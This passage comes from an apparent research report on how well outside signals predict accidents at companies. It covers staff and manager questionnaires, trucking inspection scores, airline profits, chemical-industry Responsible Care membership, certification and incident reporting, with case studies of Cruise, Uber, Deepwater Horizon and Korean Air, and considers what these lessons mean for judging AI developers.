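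The same problem arises with AI. A developer whose models write marketing copy will have fewer serious incidents than one whose models control computers or advise doctors, and its staff may be less worried about safety. A comparison that ignored how customers use the models could attribute the difference in incidents to safety climate when it was due to lower-risk uses.

### Questionnaires that companies answer about themselves

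Outsiders usually cannot survey a company's employees, but they can send its managers a questionnaire, as building firms do when they choose subcontractors. *Testing the associations between leading and lagging indicators* (Manjourides and Dennerlein, 2019) analysed the answers of 2,148 construction companies to one such questionnaire. A safety manager at each company answered 17 questions about how it managed safety, including whether it had a full-time safety manager and a safety budget. The firm that ran the questionnaire checked answers against each company's written policies and injury forms.

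Each extra point on the management scale was associated with a 9% lower rate of recordable injuries, or 5% after the researchers adjusted for the company's trade and its other answers. At 5% a point, a company at the upper quartile of the scale would have about 15% fewer injuries than a similar company at the lower quartile (95% range 6% to 23%).

That difference would be useful to a builder hiring hundreds of subcontractors, but would help little in judging any one of them. The rank correlation between the management score and the injury rate was only −0.04, and −0.07 for injuries that led to time off or restricted work. Half the companies scored 15 or more out of 17, so the questionnaire barely distinguished good companies from very good ones.

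The paper also reports that each extra point cut the odds of having any recordable injuries by 34%. This may be backwards, because the researchers' statistical software normally estimates the odds of belonging to a group with no injuries. If the paper's interpretation is right, the same model would imply that companies with more government safety citations were much less likely to have injuries, which is hard to believe.

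Programmes for specific hazards, such as falls or eye injuries, had no consistent relation to injury rates, but companies that tested for drugs and alcohol had fewer injuries. All the injury figures covered roughly the same period as the questionnaire answers, so the study does not test whether the answers can be used to predict later injuries. The companies also supplied both the answers and the injury figures, and they had a reason to look safe because they wanted to win contracts.

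In *What Measures Can Companies Use to Evaluate Safety Management Practices*, Moore, Wurzelbacher and colleagues studied questionnaires that Ohio employers sent to the state's workers' compensation insurer from 2012 to 2015. Companies that rated their safety training highly had more injury claims than others, as did those that rated themselves highly on helping injured employees return to work. Companies with many claims in one year also tended to rate these practices higher later. The researchers suggest that injuries had prompted companies to improve, and that the improvements then encouraged workers to report injuries early.

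The employers' answers about hazards were more useful. The questionnaire listed 32 hazards, such as trenches, power tools and loud noise, and 12 of them were associated with more claims or higher costs. Employers could answer these questions with facts, such as whether they dig trenches, but had to give an opinion on whether their training was excellent, knowing that their insurer would read it. On each item that asked for a rating, more than 15% of them chose the highest one.

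### What carries over to AI developers

All these studies come from ordinary workplaces such as factories and building sites, and none surveyed the staff of an AI developer. Most count injuries to employees, whereas an AI model is most likely to harm its users and third parties. Payne and colleagues' study of fires and releases is the closest parallel, but only one or two of its 12 survey statements had much predictive value.

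Employees of an AI developer may also know less about its failures than factory workers know about failures at their plants. A chemical worker can smell a leak. An engineer at an AI company may know that testing was rushed but not how often the model fails for customers, unless the company monitors this and tells its staff. The most useful survey questions would probably be about what employees see for themselves, such as whether the team fixes known faults before a release or whether anyone responds to monitoring alarms.

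Safety climate questionnaires written specifically for AI might not predict failures better than general ones. *Safety Climate and Safety Outcomes* (2019), a meta-analysis of 120 samples covering 81,213 people, found that industry-specific questionnaires were better than general ones at predicting employees' behaviour and perceptions of risk. They were no better at predicting accidents and injuries, and worse at predicting other adverse events.

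Publishing survey results would let outsiders use them, but it would also give staff a reason to rate the company too favorably, especially if they own shares in it. The results could also be out of date within months, so a yearly survey might describe how a developer worked two models ago.

Business customers can more easily send a developer a questionnaire, as builders do with subcontractors. The construction study gives some support for asking who is responsible for safety and what budget they have, and less for asking whether the company has a policy on each hazard. But a customer who compares a few developers this way will probably do only slightly better than guessing, and may learn more by asking what the model can do and where people use it.

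Even a survey of every frontier developer would include too few companies to show whether safety climate predicts their failures. Detecting a correlation of −0.24 reliably takes about 130 companies, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. A large developer could instead survey dozens of its own teams and compare the scores with later faults in what each team built, much as Bergman and colleagues did with chemical sites. The results could help the developer identify teams that need attention, but outsiders couldn't use them to judge which developer is safer.

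## Past accidents, finances, inspections and certification

Outsiders rarely see staff surveys, but in older industries they can often see accident files, inspection results, company accounts and membership lists for safety programmes. Researchers have compared these records with accidents at airlines, trucking companies and chemical plants. Some help predict accidents, but usually only slightly. Membership of a voluntary safety programme is sometimes associated with more accidents.

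### Scores for truck and bus companies

The United States has about 550,000 truck and bus companies, too many for the government to investigate each one. Since 2010, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) has used a scoring system to decide which to investigate first. The National Academies' *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017) describes how the scores work. Inspectors check more than 3 million vehicles a year, mostly at the roadside, for about 900 possible violations. The system sorts the violations into six categories, such as unsafe driving, working hours and vehicle maintenance.

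Each violation has a weight, which is higher if the violation is recent or more relevant to future crashes. In most categories, a company's score is its weighted violations divided by its number of inspections, so a company doesn't look worse just because inspectors stop its trucks often. A seventh category counts the company's own crashes. The scores cover two years. FMCSA then ranks each company against similar ones, and those above a threshold can expect action ranging from a warning letter to a fine or an order to stop operating.

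Many companies are too small to have enough inspections, violations or crashes for a ranking. The National Academies report that FMCSA can rank only about 200,000 of the 550,000 companies.

FMCSA's *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024) gives crash rates for the companies that a revised version of the system would flag. These companies had 7.77 crashes per 100 vehicles, 55% more than the national rate of 5.00 over the same period. Those flagged for unsafe driving had 10.63, more than twice the national rate. These gaps are evidence that the scores predict crashes only if the crashes came after the scores. If some of the same crashes helped put companies on the list, part of the gap reflects how the companies were chosen.

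As with questionnaires for subcontractors, a business would learn little about any one company from even a true forecast of this strength. Suppose two companies have ten trucks each, one with the flagged group's average crash rate and the other with the national rate. The first has a 54% chance of at least one crash over the period, and the second has a 39% chance. A business that refuses to hire the flagged company will often be turning away one that would have had no crashes.

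A serious violation can also be a poor predictor of crashes if inspectors rarely find it. The existing system scores drug and alcohol violations separately, but there are too few to identify companies with high crash rates. The revised system would count them as unsafe driving.

### The 2017 review and what followed

Trucking companies and others complained that the scores varied too much between states, counted crashes that were not the company's fault and did not predict future crashes. In 2015, Congress ordered a review by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. The panel found the system's structure reasonable and its way of choosing companies defensible, but many details rested on expert opinion that nobody had tested well enough against data.

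The panel saw the scores as a way to find companies that neglect safety, so that FMCSA can make them change before they crash. A score can be useful for that purpose even if it predicts crashes poorly. The panel did not think that FMCSA should try to predict crashes from these records. Crashes have many causes that the records leave out, and small companies crash too rarely for a model to learn much about them.

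The panel recommended replacing the expert weights with item response theory, a method examiners use to score tests. An exam question that strong students get right and weak students get wrong is better evidence of ability than one everybody gets right. Similarly, the model would estimate from the data how much each type of violation indicates about a company's underlying safety. It would also show how uncertain each company's rank was.

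The data also needed improving, because many companies' mileage figures were missing or out of date and a sizeable share of the crash data was missing. The panel also wanted FMCSA to collect figures on driver turnover and pay, because drivers who earn more, or whose pay does not depend on miles driven, have fewer crashes. Such figures are better evidence of a company's real priorities than a written safety policy is.

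FMCSA built the recommended model and then rejected it. Heavy Duty Trucking quotes the agency as finding "many limitations and practical challenges". FMCSA's *Revised Carrier Safety Measurement System* (2023) proposed simpler changes to the old system, and the agency announced the final version in November 2024. The new version combines 959 violations into 116 groups and gives each a weight of 1 or 2 instead of 1 to 10. By FMCSA's analysis, it would flag 3% more companies than the existing system, and the flagged companies' crash rate would be 10% higher, so the cruder weights don't seem to have made the system worse. FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026* listed the overhaul as still in the pipeline.

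The agency had planned to call the new groups "safety categories" but chose "compliance categories" after the American Trucking Associations suggested it. Although the trucking industry had an interest in the change, the new name is accurate because the scores mostly measure whether companies follow rules.

The public can no longer see most of the rankings, because the 2015 law made FMCSA remove those of truck companies from its website. Bus companies' rankings are still public, as are inspection and crash records for both kinds of company. The panel declined to say whether FMCSA should publish all the rankings. It wanted the agency to first measure how often the system flags safe companies and misses dangerous ones.

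### Airline profits

A company's finances might predict its accidents because safety costs money. An airline short of cash can put off maintenance or hire less experienced pilots, and one close to bankruptcy has less to lose from a crash. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose counted an event as an accident if it involved a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft.

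Rose modelled each airline's expected accidents in a year as its number of flights times an accident rate. The rate depended on the airline's operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin matters because an accident can itself reduce profits. The model also allowed for the length of flights, the airline's experience, the share of flights abroad, operations in Alaska and the general improvement in safety over time.

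Airlines with higher profit margins had fewer accidents the following year. A margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from Rose's standard error, runs from 14% fewer to 1% more.

One explanation is that good managers both make more money and prevent more accidents. Rose tested this by comparing each airline only with its own long-run average, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in management. The relation became stronger, so profits themselves probably affect safety. The table shows the results by airline size, converted to the same 7.6-point rise in margin.

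| Flights a year | Airlines | Change in accidents the next year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | 15 | −19% | −30% to −7% |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | 14 | −13% | −21% to −4% |
| Over 225,000 | 6 | −5% | −13% to +3% |

The effect looks strongest at small airlines, although the ranges overlap. Rose suggests that large airlines may borrow more easily in a bad year, or that regulators may watch them more closely.

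Profits would still have been little help to a passenger choosing an airline. The airlines averaged 1.35 accidents a year, so a 7.4% reduction is about one accident fewer every ten years. Where and how far an airline flew mattered far more. Alaskan airlines had about three and a half times the accident rate of comparable airlines elsewhere, and airlines whose average flight was 350 miles longer had 28% more accidents per flight.

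Other researchers have only partly confirmed the result. Earlier studies had found little relation between finances and accidents, but Rose points out that their samples were too small to detect one. Rose also cites William Evans's study of 105 airlines from 1970 to 1987, which produced nearly identical estimates with wider margins of error. Evans used profits from the same year as the accidents, so his study does not test whether profits predict later accidents.

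A later study by Madsen, covering 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, found a different pattern. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target. For every 10% that profits differed from the target, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. Managers who can almost reach a target may save on safety to get there, perhaps without noticing.

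Rose's results suggest that a financially terrible year should lead to more accidents at an airline, while Madsen's suggest that it should go with fewer. They measured profit differently and studied mostly different decades, so both could be right. But an outsider who reads that a company has missed its profit target by a wide margin cannot tell from this research whether to expect more accidents or fewer.

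### Who joined Responsible Care

Companies join safety programmes partly for others to see, so membership is a more deliberate signal than profits. The best-studied example is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's main trade association set up in the late 1980s. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

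King and Lenox describe the programme's first decade in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme. The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices for preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies, but set no targets for results. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

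King and Lenox compared members with non-members using official data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then measured whether each plant emitted more or less than others of its size in the same industry. They measured how well known each company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands.

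The companies that joined were larger and better known than the others, and more of their business was in chemicals. They also tended to work in dirtier parts of the industry and to pollute more than similar companies in the same part, so an outsider who took membership as a sign of a clean company would have been wrong on average. Famous companies join because they suffer most when the public distrusts the whole industry, and heavy polluters join because membership offers some protection from campaigners, regulators and lawsuits.

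After the programme began, members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members, relative to other plants of the same type. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, but that test is weak because few companies joined or left the programme during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. At best, the data show no sign that the programme reduced its members' pollution, even though the industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half.

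The programme may have been more successful at protecting reputations. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other chemical companies after the programme began.

### Fewer accidents but not less pollution

Accidents give a different result from emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, studied nearly 3,000 American chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted 304 accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. In an average year, 1.59% of members' plants had such an accident, compared with 1.12% of other plants, so members' plants were about 40% more likely to have one.

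More dangerous companies may have been keener to join the programme, so this simple comparison does not show that the programme caused accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran needed a factor that affected whether a company joined but not how often its plants had accidents. They used the share of a company's toxic emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants. Federal rules already forced companies to cut these pollutants, so a company that emitted a lot of them could join at little extra cost.

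With this method, the researchers estimated that joining reduced accidents at members' plants from 4.31 per 100 plants a year to 1.32, a fall of 69%. The evidence for such a large effect is thin. The estimate was statistically significant only at the 10% level, and it implies that without the programme, members' plants would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members' plants actually had. When the researchers instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

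The method also depends on the assumption that hazardous air pollutants have no separate connection with accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the equipment for capturing fumes has little to do with preventing falls or explosions. But a company that rebuilds part of a plant to meet pollution rules might also make it safer, and the method would then count that improvement as an effect of the programme.

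The same two researchers also studied emissions and estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. They agree with King and Lenox that the programme did not reduce pollution, so the studies conflict mostly because accidents and emissions are different outcomes. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and legal costs. Managers can prevent some accidents just by being more attentive, and workers have good reason to cooperate. Reducing pollution often requires expensive equipment that may bring the company no return.

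A safety programme can thus reduce accidents at the companies that join while membership remains a sign of above-average danger. A trade association or regulator needs to know whether the programme works, but an outsider choosing between two chemical companies needs to know which will have more accidents. In the raw figures, members had more accidents. Membership would indicate fewer accidents only after adjusting for how dangerous each company's work was, and the researchers needed several databases and a contested statistical method to do that.

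Any benefit may also have faded. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) applied a similar model to data from 1995–2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. Li and colleagues suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

### Outside certification

A safety promise should be more reliable if somebody checks it, but at first hardly anyone checked Responsible Care. Li and colleagues report that in 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 of the participating plants with nine questions about their safety and environmental policies, which the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and few of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996. When the group repeated the survey two years later, only a quarter of the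 plants were willing and able to provide the information.

From 2005, the association required every member to get certified by an independent auditor and to renew the certificate every three years. Li and colleagues compared how accidents changed at members' and non-members' plants after this began. They found no significant effect, whether they counted all serious accidents, only fatal ones or only those related to the programme's codes. The published version, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), used 1,136 plants and reached the same conclusion. Serious accidents are so rare at chemical plants that a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

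*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* examined emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on average either. The auditors certified how companies managed safety and pollution, and a company can have an approved procedure for every hazard and still have as many leaks as before.

Government inspectors nevertheless seem to have treated members as safer. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?*, found strong evidence that members faced less pressure from workplace safety inspections. Fewer inspections mean fewer recorded violations, so a company's good reputation can make its official record look cleaner. The record is then not independent evidence that the company deserves its reputation.

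### Companies that report more incidents

Rose's airline data help show whether companies that report many incidents are dangerous or just thorough, because accidents are harder to hide than smaller incidents. An incident was any event other than an accident that created a hazard or potential hazard, and airlines had some freedom to decide what qualified. From 1981 to 1986, airlines reported 87 incidents per million flights and had about 3 accidents per million.

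If reported incidents were a good measure of danger, factors associated with more accidents would also be associated with more incidents. The table compares Rose's estimates for accidents and incidents. The estimates come from somewhat different models, and the accident data cover a longer period.

| Difference between airlines or years | Accidents per flight | Reported incidents per flight |
|---|---|---|
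| Flights abroad rather than at home | 35% more | 95% to 99% fewer |
| Average flight 350 miles longer | 28% more | 11% more |
| 2.5 billion more miles of experience | No clear difference | 63% fewer |
| Margin 7.6 points higher, small airline | 19% fewer | 27% to 47% fewer |
| Margin 7.6 points higher, large airline | No clear difference | 6% to 11% more |

Flights abroad had more accidents than domestic flights but almost no reported incidents. Rose thinks under-reporting probably explains at least part of this, because American regulators knew less about what happened outside the country, but Rose could not tell how much of the difference was real. If the ratio of incidents to accidents was the same abroad as at home, airlines were only about 1% to 4% as likely to report an incident abroad as one at home.

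Large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable, with no clear change in accidents. They may have spent some of the extra money on finding and recording problems. Technology can also change how many incidents are reported. In the mid-1980s, software began to report automatically when aircraft came too close together. Reported near collisions then seemed to rise, but Rose did not think this necessarily meant that flying had become more dangerous.

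Airlines with more reports were more dangerous in some comparisons, safer in others and not clearly different in the rest, so the number of reports did not consistently indicate how safe an airline was.

The ratio of minor incidents to serious accidents may be more useful than either number alone. An airline with several accidents but hardly any reported incidents is probably failing to report incidents, as airlines abroad may have done. This check works only if outsiders learn of nearly all the serious accidents. It also requires enough accidents to calculate a ratio, and most companies have too few.

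### The signals compared

The table compares these signals with the main ones from cars, self-driving tests and workplaces. The strengths are not on a common scale because some come from raw comparisons and others from models that allow for differences between companies. The last column gives each signal's closest equivalent at an AI developer, but nobody has tested whether these equivalents predict failures.

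| Signal | Industry | How well it predicted failures | Nearest equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents in the previous year | Chemical sites | Correlation of 0.71 with the next year's, partly because large sites have more incidents every year | Serious failures of the developer's earlier models |
| Inspection and crash scores | Trucks and buses | Flagged companies had 55% more crashes per vehicle than the national average | Results of independent tests of its models |
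| Previous year's profit margin | Airlines | 7% fewer accidents for a margin one standard deviation higher, but a later study found a different pattern | Its finances and the pressure to meet revenue targets |
| Membership of a voluntary safety programme | Chemical plants | Members' plants were about 40% more likely to have a serious accident, although joining may have reduced the risk | Signing voluntary safety commitments |
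| Certification by outside auditors | Chemical plants | No detectable change in accidents | An audit of how it manages risk |
| Number of incidents reported | Airlines | No consistent relation with accidents | Number of failures it publishes |
| Staff survey of safety climate | Many workplaces | Correlation of −0.24 with later injuries | A survey of its staff |
| Managers' answers to a safety questionnaire | Construction | Rank correlation of −0.04 with injuries over roughly the same period | Its answers to a customer's questionnaire |
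| Owners' ratings of quality | Cars | Correlation of −0.28 with recalls, but about −0.03 after allowing for nationality | Users' ratings of its products |
| Disengagements per mile | Self-driving tests | No rank correlation with crashes across a handful of companies | Failure rates from its own tests |

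## Case reports where reputation and record came apart

Averages across hundreds of plants or airlines show how well a signal predicts accidents, but not how a company gets a reputation it doesn't deserve. Official investigators can sometimes find this out by reading internal documents and questioning staff. Their reports on Cruise, Uber and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig describe reassuring evidence that had little to do with the danger. Korean Air is the reverse case, an airline that became safe after earning a terrible reputation.

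### Cruise

In the summer of 2023, Cruise had California's best disengagement figures and permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), people once saw Cruise as a leader in the technology, and it planned to run robotaxis in more than a dozen cities. But its crash rate in San Francisco at the time was about four times Waymo's.

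On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. According to Cruise, the car's software mistook the impact for a side collision. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, injuring her seriously.

A human driver had caused the accident, and Cruise said its car could not have avoided hitting the pedestrian. But the car then dragged her, which was Cruise's own failure, and regulators did not get a full account of it. Cruise tried to show them a 45-second video that included the dragging, but Electrek reports that connection problems cut it short. Cruise's staff relied on the video instead of telling the officials what had happened.

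California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise then stopped its driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive and other senior managers resigned, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024).

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated on Cruise's behalf. Its lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents (Rogerson, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, 2024). They blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators (Fortune, 2024), but found no intentional deception (SiliconANGLE, *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident*, 2024).

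That last finding is hard to reconcile with Cruise's admission to federal prosecutors in November 2024 that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The admission deserves more weight than the finding, which came from a law firm Cruise had hired. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine over the false report. It had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal car safety regulator over incomplete crash reports and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

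The data behind Cruise's high crash rate were already public, but its attitude to regulators was visible mainly to regulators and Cruise's staff. Much of Cruise's good reputation rested on figures it had reported itself. Its account of one crash left out the worst part, which made those earlier figures less believable because they might have been incomplete too.

### Uber

In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company would not apply for a permit, but Arizona's governor publicly welcomed the cars. By March 2018, Uber had 40 test cars and 254 test drivers in Tempe, Arizona.

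On the evening of 18 March, one of those cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other. Each change discarded the history of her movements, so the software could not predict her path. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

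The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait a second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm. It still did not brake hard after that second, because they had programmed it to do so only when that could prevent a crash, not when it could only make one less severe.

Uber relied on the test driver to step in. But the driver was streaming a television show on a phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

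Uber had removed other safeguards. It had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking because that system's radar and the radar on Uber's self-driving system interfered with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars.

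The cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and usually did so after someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager responsible only for safety. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman as saying that Uber "did not make safety the top priority".

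Uber's crash record would not have revealed much of this. Its test cars had 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, but in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Even if nobody had died on those trips, the true rate could have been as high as one death per 17,000 trips (the upper end of a 95% range). The driver involved had completed the route 73 times and earned a performance reward the previous quarter.

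A good record can make a test more dangerous. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor an automated system less carefully when it rarely fails. As the software improves, the test driver therefore becomes less likely to catch its remaining faults.

Uber's managers could have seen nearly all the warning signs. They used motorised dummies to train test drivers to watch for jaywalkers, while the software did not account for jaywalking. Outsiders could see that each car now carried one person instead of two. State officials could have asked for much more, but IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that they had collected no safety information from self-driving companies.

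### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while working on BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The cause was a blowout, an uncontrolled flow of oil and gas from the well. The explosion killed 11 people, nine of them employees of Transocean, the contractor that owned the rig. More than four million barrels of oil then leaked into the sea.

Transocean had seemed a safe company before the Macondo blowout. Its chief executive later told Congress that in 2009 it had recorded its lowest injury rate ever and won a safety award from the federal offshore regulator. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) found that executives were visiting the rig when the accident happened, partly to celebrate its excellent injury rate.

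As at BP's Texas City refinery, a low injury rate was a poor indicator of the risk of a disaster. Protective equipment and tidy decks prevent slips, falls and blows from dropped objects, but preventing a blowout depends on sound cement in the well, drilling fluid heavy enough to hold back the pressure, and a crew that reads pressure tests correctly.

A history without blowouts is not much more informative. Suppose one rig has a 1% chance of a blowout each year and another has a 0.1% chance. The first is ten times as dangerous, but it still has a 90% chance of going ten years without a blowout, compared with 99% for the second. Ten years without a blowout therefore barely helps to tell them apart.

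Events that can lead to a blowout are more frequent than blowouts and are a better guide. One is a kick, when fluid from the surrounding rock enters the well unexpectedly. The Chemical Safety Board suggests counting kicks and timing how quickly crews respond. BP's 2009 safety figures for the Gulf covered injuries, spills and gas releases, but not kicks. The same document had rows for overdue inspections and assessments of major accident risks, but neither row had any numbers.

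Transocean also required every worker on the rig to submit a card each day describing safe or unsafe behaviour. Many cards reported problems such as missing safety glasses, because those are easy to see. Some workers withheld reports because they feared a card would get a colleague punished or fired. Reviewers from Lloyd's Register, a safety consultancy, noted such fears in March 2010, a month before the blowout.

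In September 2009, Transocean's president wrote to senior managers that the company's indicators "have nothing to do with actually preventing accidents". The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) reports that BP and Transocean had also both experienced near misses with lessons that could have helped at Macondo.

Transocean's executives received safety bonuses for 2010, even though the company lost a rig and nine employees that year. Transocean (2011) explained the formula in a letter to the US financial regulator. Safety made up 25% of the target bonus, split equally between the injury rate and a score for how serious each incident could have been. The injury rate was 0.74 per 200,000 hours worked, just missing the target of 0.73, and the severity score beat its target. The formula therefore set the safety payout at 115% of its target.

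The deaths had little effect on the formula's result because the injury rate counts a death as one case, the same as a cut that needs stitches. At a company with 20,000 full-time workers, nine deaths would raise the rate by less than 0.05. The severity scale gave a maximum of 30 points to any incident that could kill someone, even if it could kill a whole crew.

The board's pay committee cancelled the injury-rate half because of the deaths, cutting the safety payout to 67.4% of its target. Executives received 44.8% of their total target bonuses. Safety contributed about 17 of those percentage points (25% of 67.4), more than a third of the money. The year before, the committee had cancelled all bonuses after four deaths in different parts of the world.

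Transocean told shareholders that, by these measures, 2010 was "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". Fortune (2011) reported that the company later conceded the claim "may have been insensitive". After a public outcry, the executives donated their safety bonuses to the victims' families.

Comparing Transocean with its competitors might not have helped BP much. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling traced the blowout to mistakes by BP, Transocean and the cementing contractor Halliburton, and concluded that these mistakes cast doubt on the safety culture of the whole industry. If every company neglects the same hazard, a customer who uses an accurate ranking to pick the safest one is still exposed to it.

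### Korean Air

Korean Air deserved its bad reputation for safety. It had at least five fatal crashes between 1980 and 1999, not counting an airliner that a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983 and another that North Korean agents bombed in 1987. The worst of the five was at Guam in August 1997, when a Boeing 747 hit a hill short of the runway, killing 228 of the 254 people aboard. The NTSB blamed the captain's handling of the approach and the other two crew members' failure to monitor it properly. It also criticised the airline's training.

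Two Korean Air cargo planes crashed in 1999. After the first crash, Delta Air Lines suspended an agreement to sell seats on Korean Air's flights. In 2000, Korean Air hired a former Delta executive to run its flight operations. The airline brought in outside instructors, demanded better English from its pilots, and trained junior pilots to speak up when a captain made a mistake.

Over the next two decades, the airline had no fatal crashes. At its earlier rate of one every four years, it would have had about five, and the chance of having none would have been less than 1%. Flying became safer at most airlines over the same period, so the reforms may not fully explain the improvement.

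Someone watching only the accident record would have had to wait many years to tell whether Korean Air had become safer. If its risk of a fatal crash had not changed, the airline would still have had a 29% chance of going five years without one, and a 5% chance of going 12 years.

The airline's reputation within the industry recovered sooner. Delta resumed the agreement within a few years, and in 2006 a trade magazine gave Korean Air an award for its transformation. The accident record could not yet have justified much confidence, but a partner airline can examine training and procedures directly. Passengers could not do this, so they had good reason to stay wary longer.

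### Warning signs in more than one case

Some of the problems that investigators found appear in several of these cases.

| Warning sign | Where it appeared | Who could have seen it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The reassuring numbers measured something other than the main danger | Cruise's disengagements, Transocean's injury rate | Anyone who asked what the numbers covered |
| People with bad news did not pass it on | Cruise's dealings with regulators, the Deepwater Horizon's crew | Staff, and occasionally regulators or consultants |
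| The company had a way to check for a danger but hardly used it | Uber's cameras, BP's empty rows for inspections and risk assessments | Managers, and regulators if they had asked |
| Regulators asked for too little | Arizona's oversight of Uber, American oversight of offshore drilling | Anyone who read the rules |

Silence is probably the most dangerous of these signs because it also hides the others. It may also have played a part at Guam, where two crew members failed to correct the captain. Outsiders can rarely observe silence directly, but they can check for the first and last signs with only public documents and some knowledge of how the technology fails.

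### Cases chosen by their outcome

These cases prove that a company's reputation can be a poor guide to its risk, and they show some of the ways this happens. They can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because each case is well known for its striking outcome, and well-regarded companies that go on to have no accidents don't get long investigations.

The Chemical Safety Board names several other plants that had low injury rates before a disaster. One is Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, which won a national safety award a few weeks before an explosion killed seven workers in April 2010. But the Board does not count the plants that won such awards and did not explode, so even this longer list cannot show whether winners are any more or less dangerous than other refineries.

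Judging a warning sign also requires comparing companies that had disasters with companies that didn't. Suppose ten of 1,000 companies have a disaster, and investigators find a certain warning sign at nine of them. How well the sign predicts disaster depends on how common it is at the other 990, which nobody investigates.

| Share of the 990 other companies with the sign | Chance of disaster with the sign | Chance of disaster without it |
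|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 0.1% |

The investigators would write the same ten reports in all three rows. The sign is worthless in the first row and very useful in the last, although more than 90% of the companies with it in the last row still avoid disaster.

The programmer Dan Luu, commenting on the law firm's report about Cruise, argues that the conduct condemned there is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large ones. This is one person's judgment, but if it is right, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators would do little to distinguish the next company that fails as Cruise did from its competitors.

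Selection also exaggerates Korean Air's recovery. An airline that attracts attention after a run of crashes has probably been unlucky as well as unsafe, so its record would tend to improve even without reform. If Korean Air's true rate of fatal crashes before 2000 was only half the observed rate, the chance of two decades without one, even if safety had not improved, rises from under 1% to about 8%.

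## Records of AI incidents

AI incident databases cover far more failures than official investigations do, but in much less detail. A developer's total in one of these databases isn't a reliable safety record, because it depends heavily on how many people use the developer's products and how closely journalists follow the company.

### Where the entries come from

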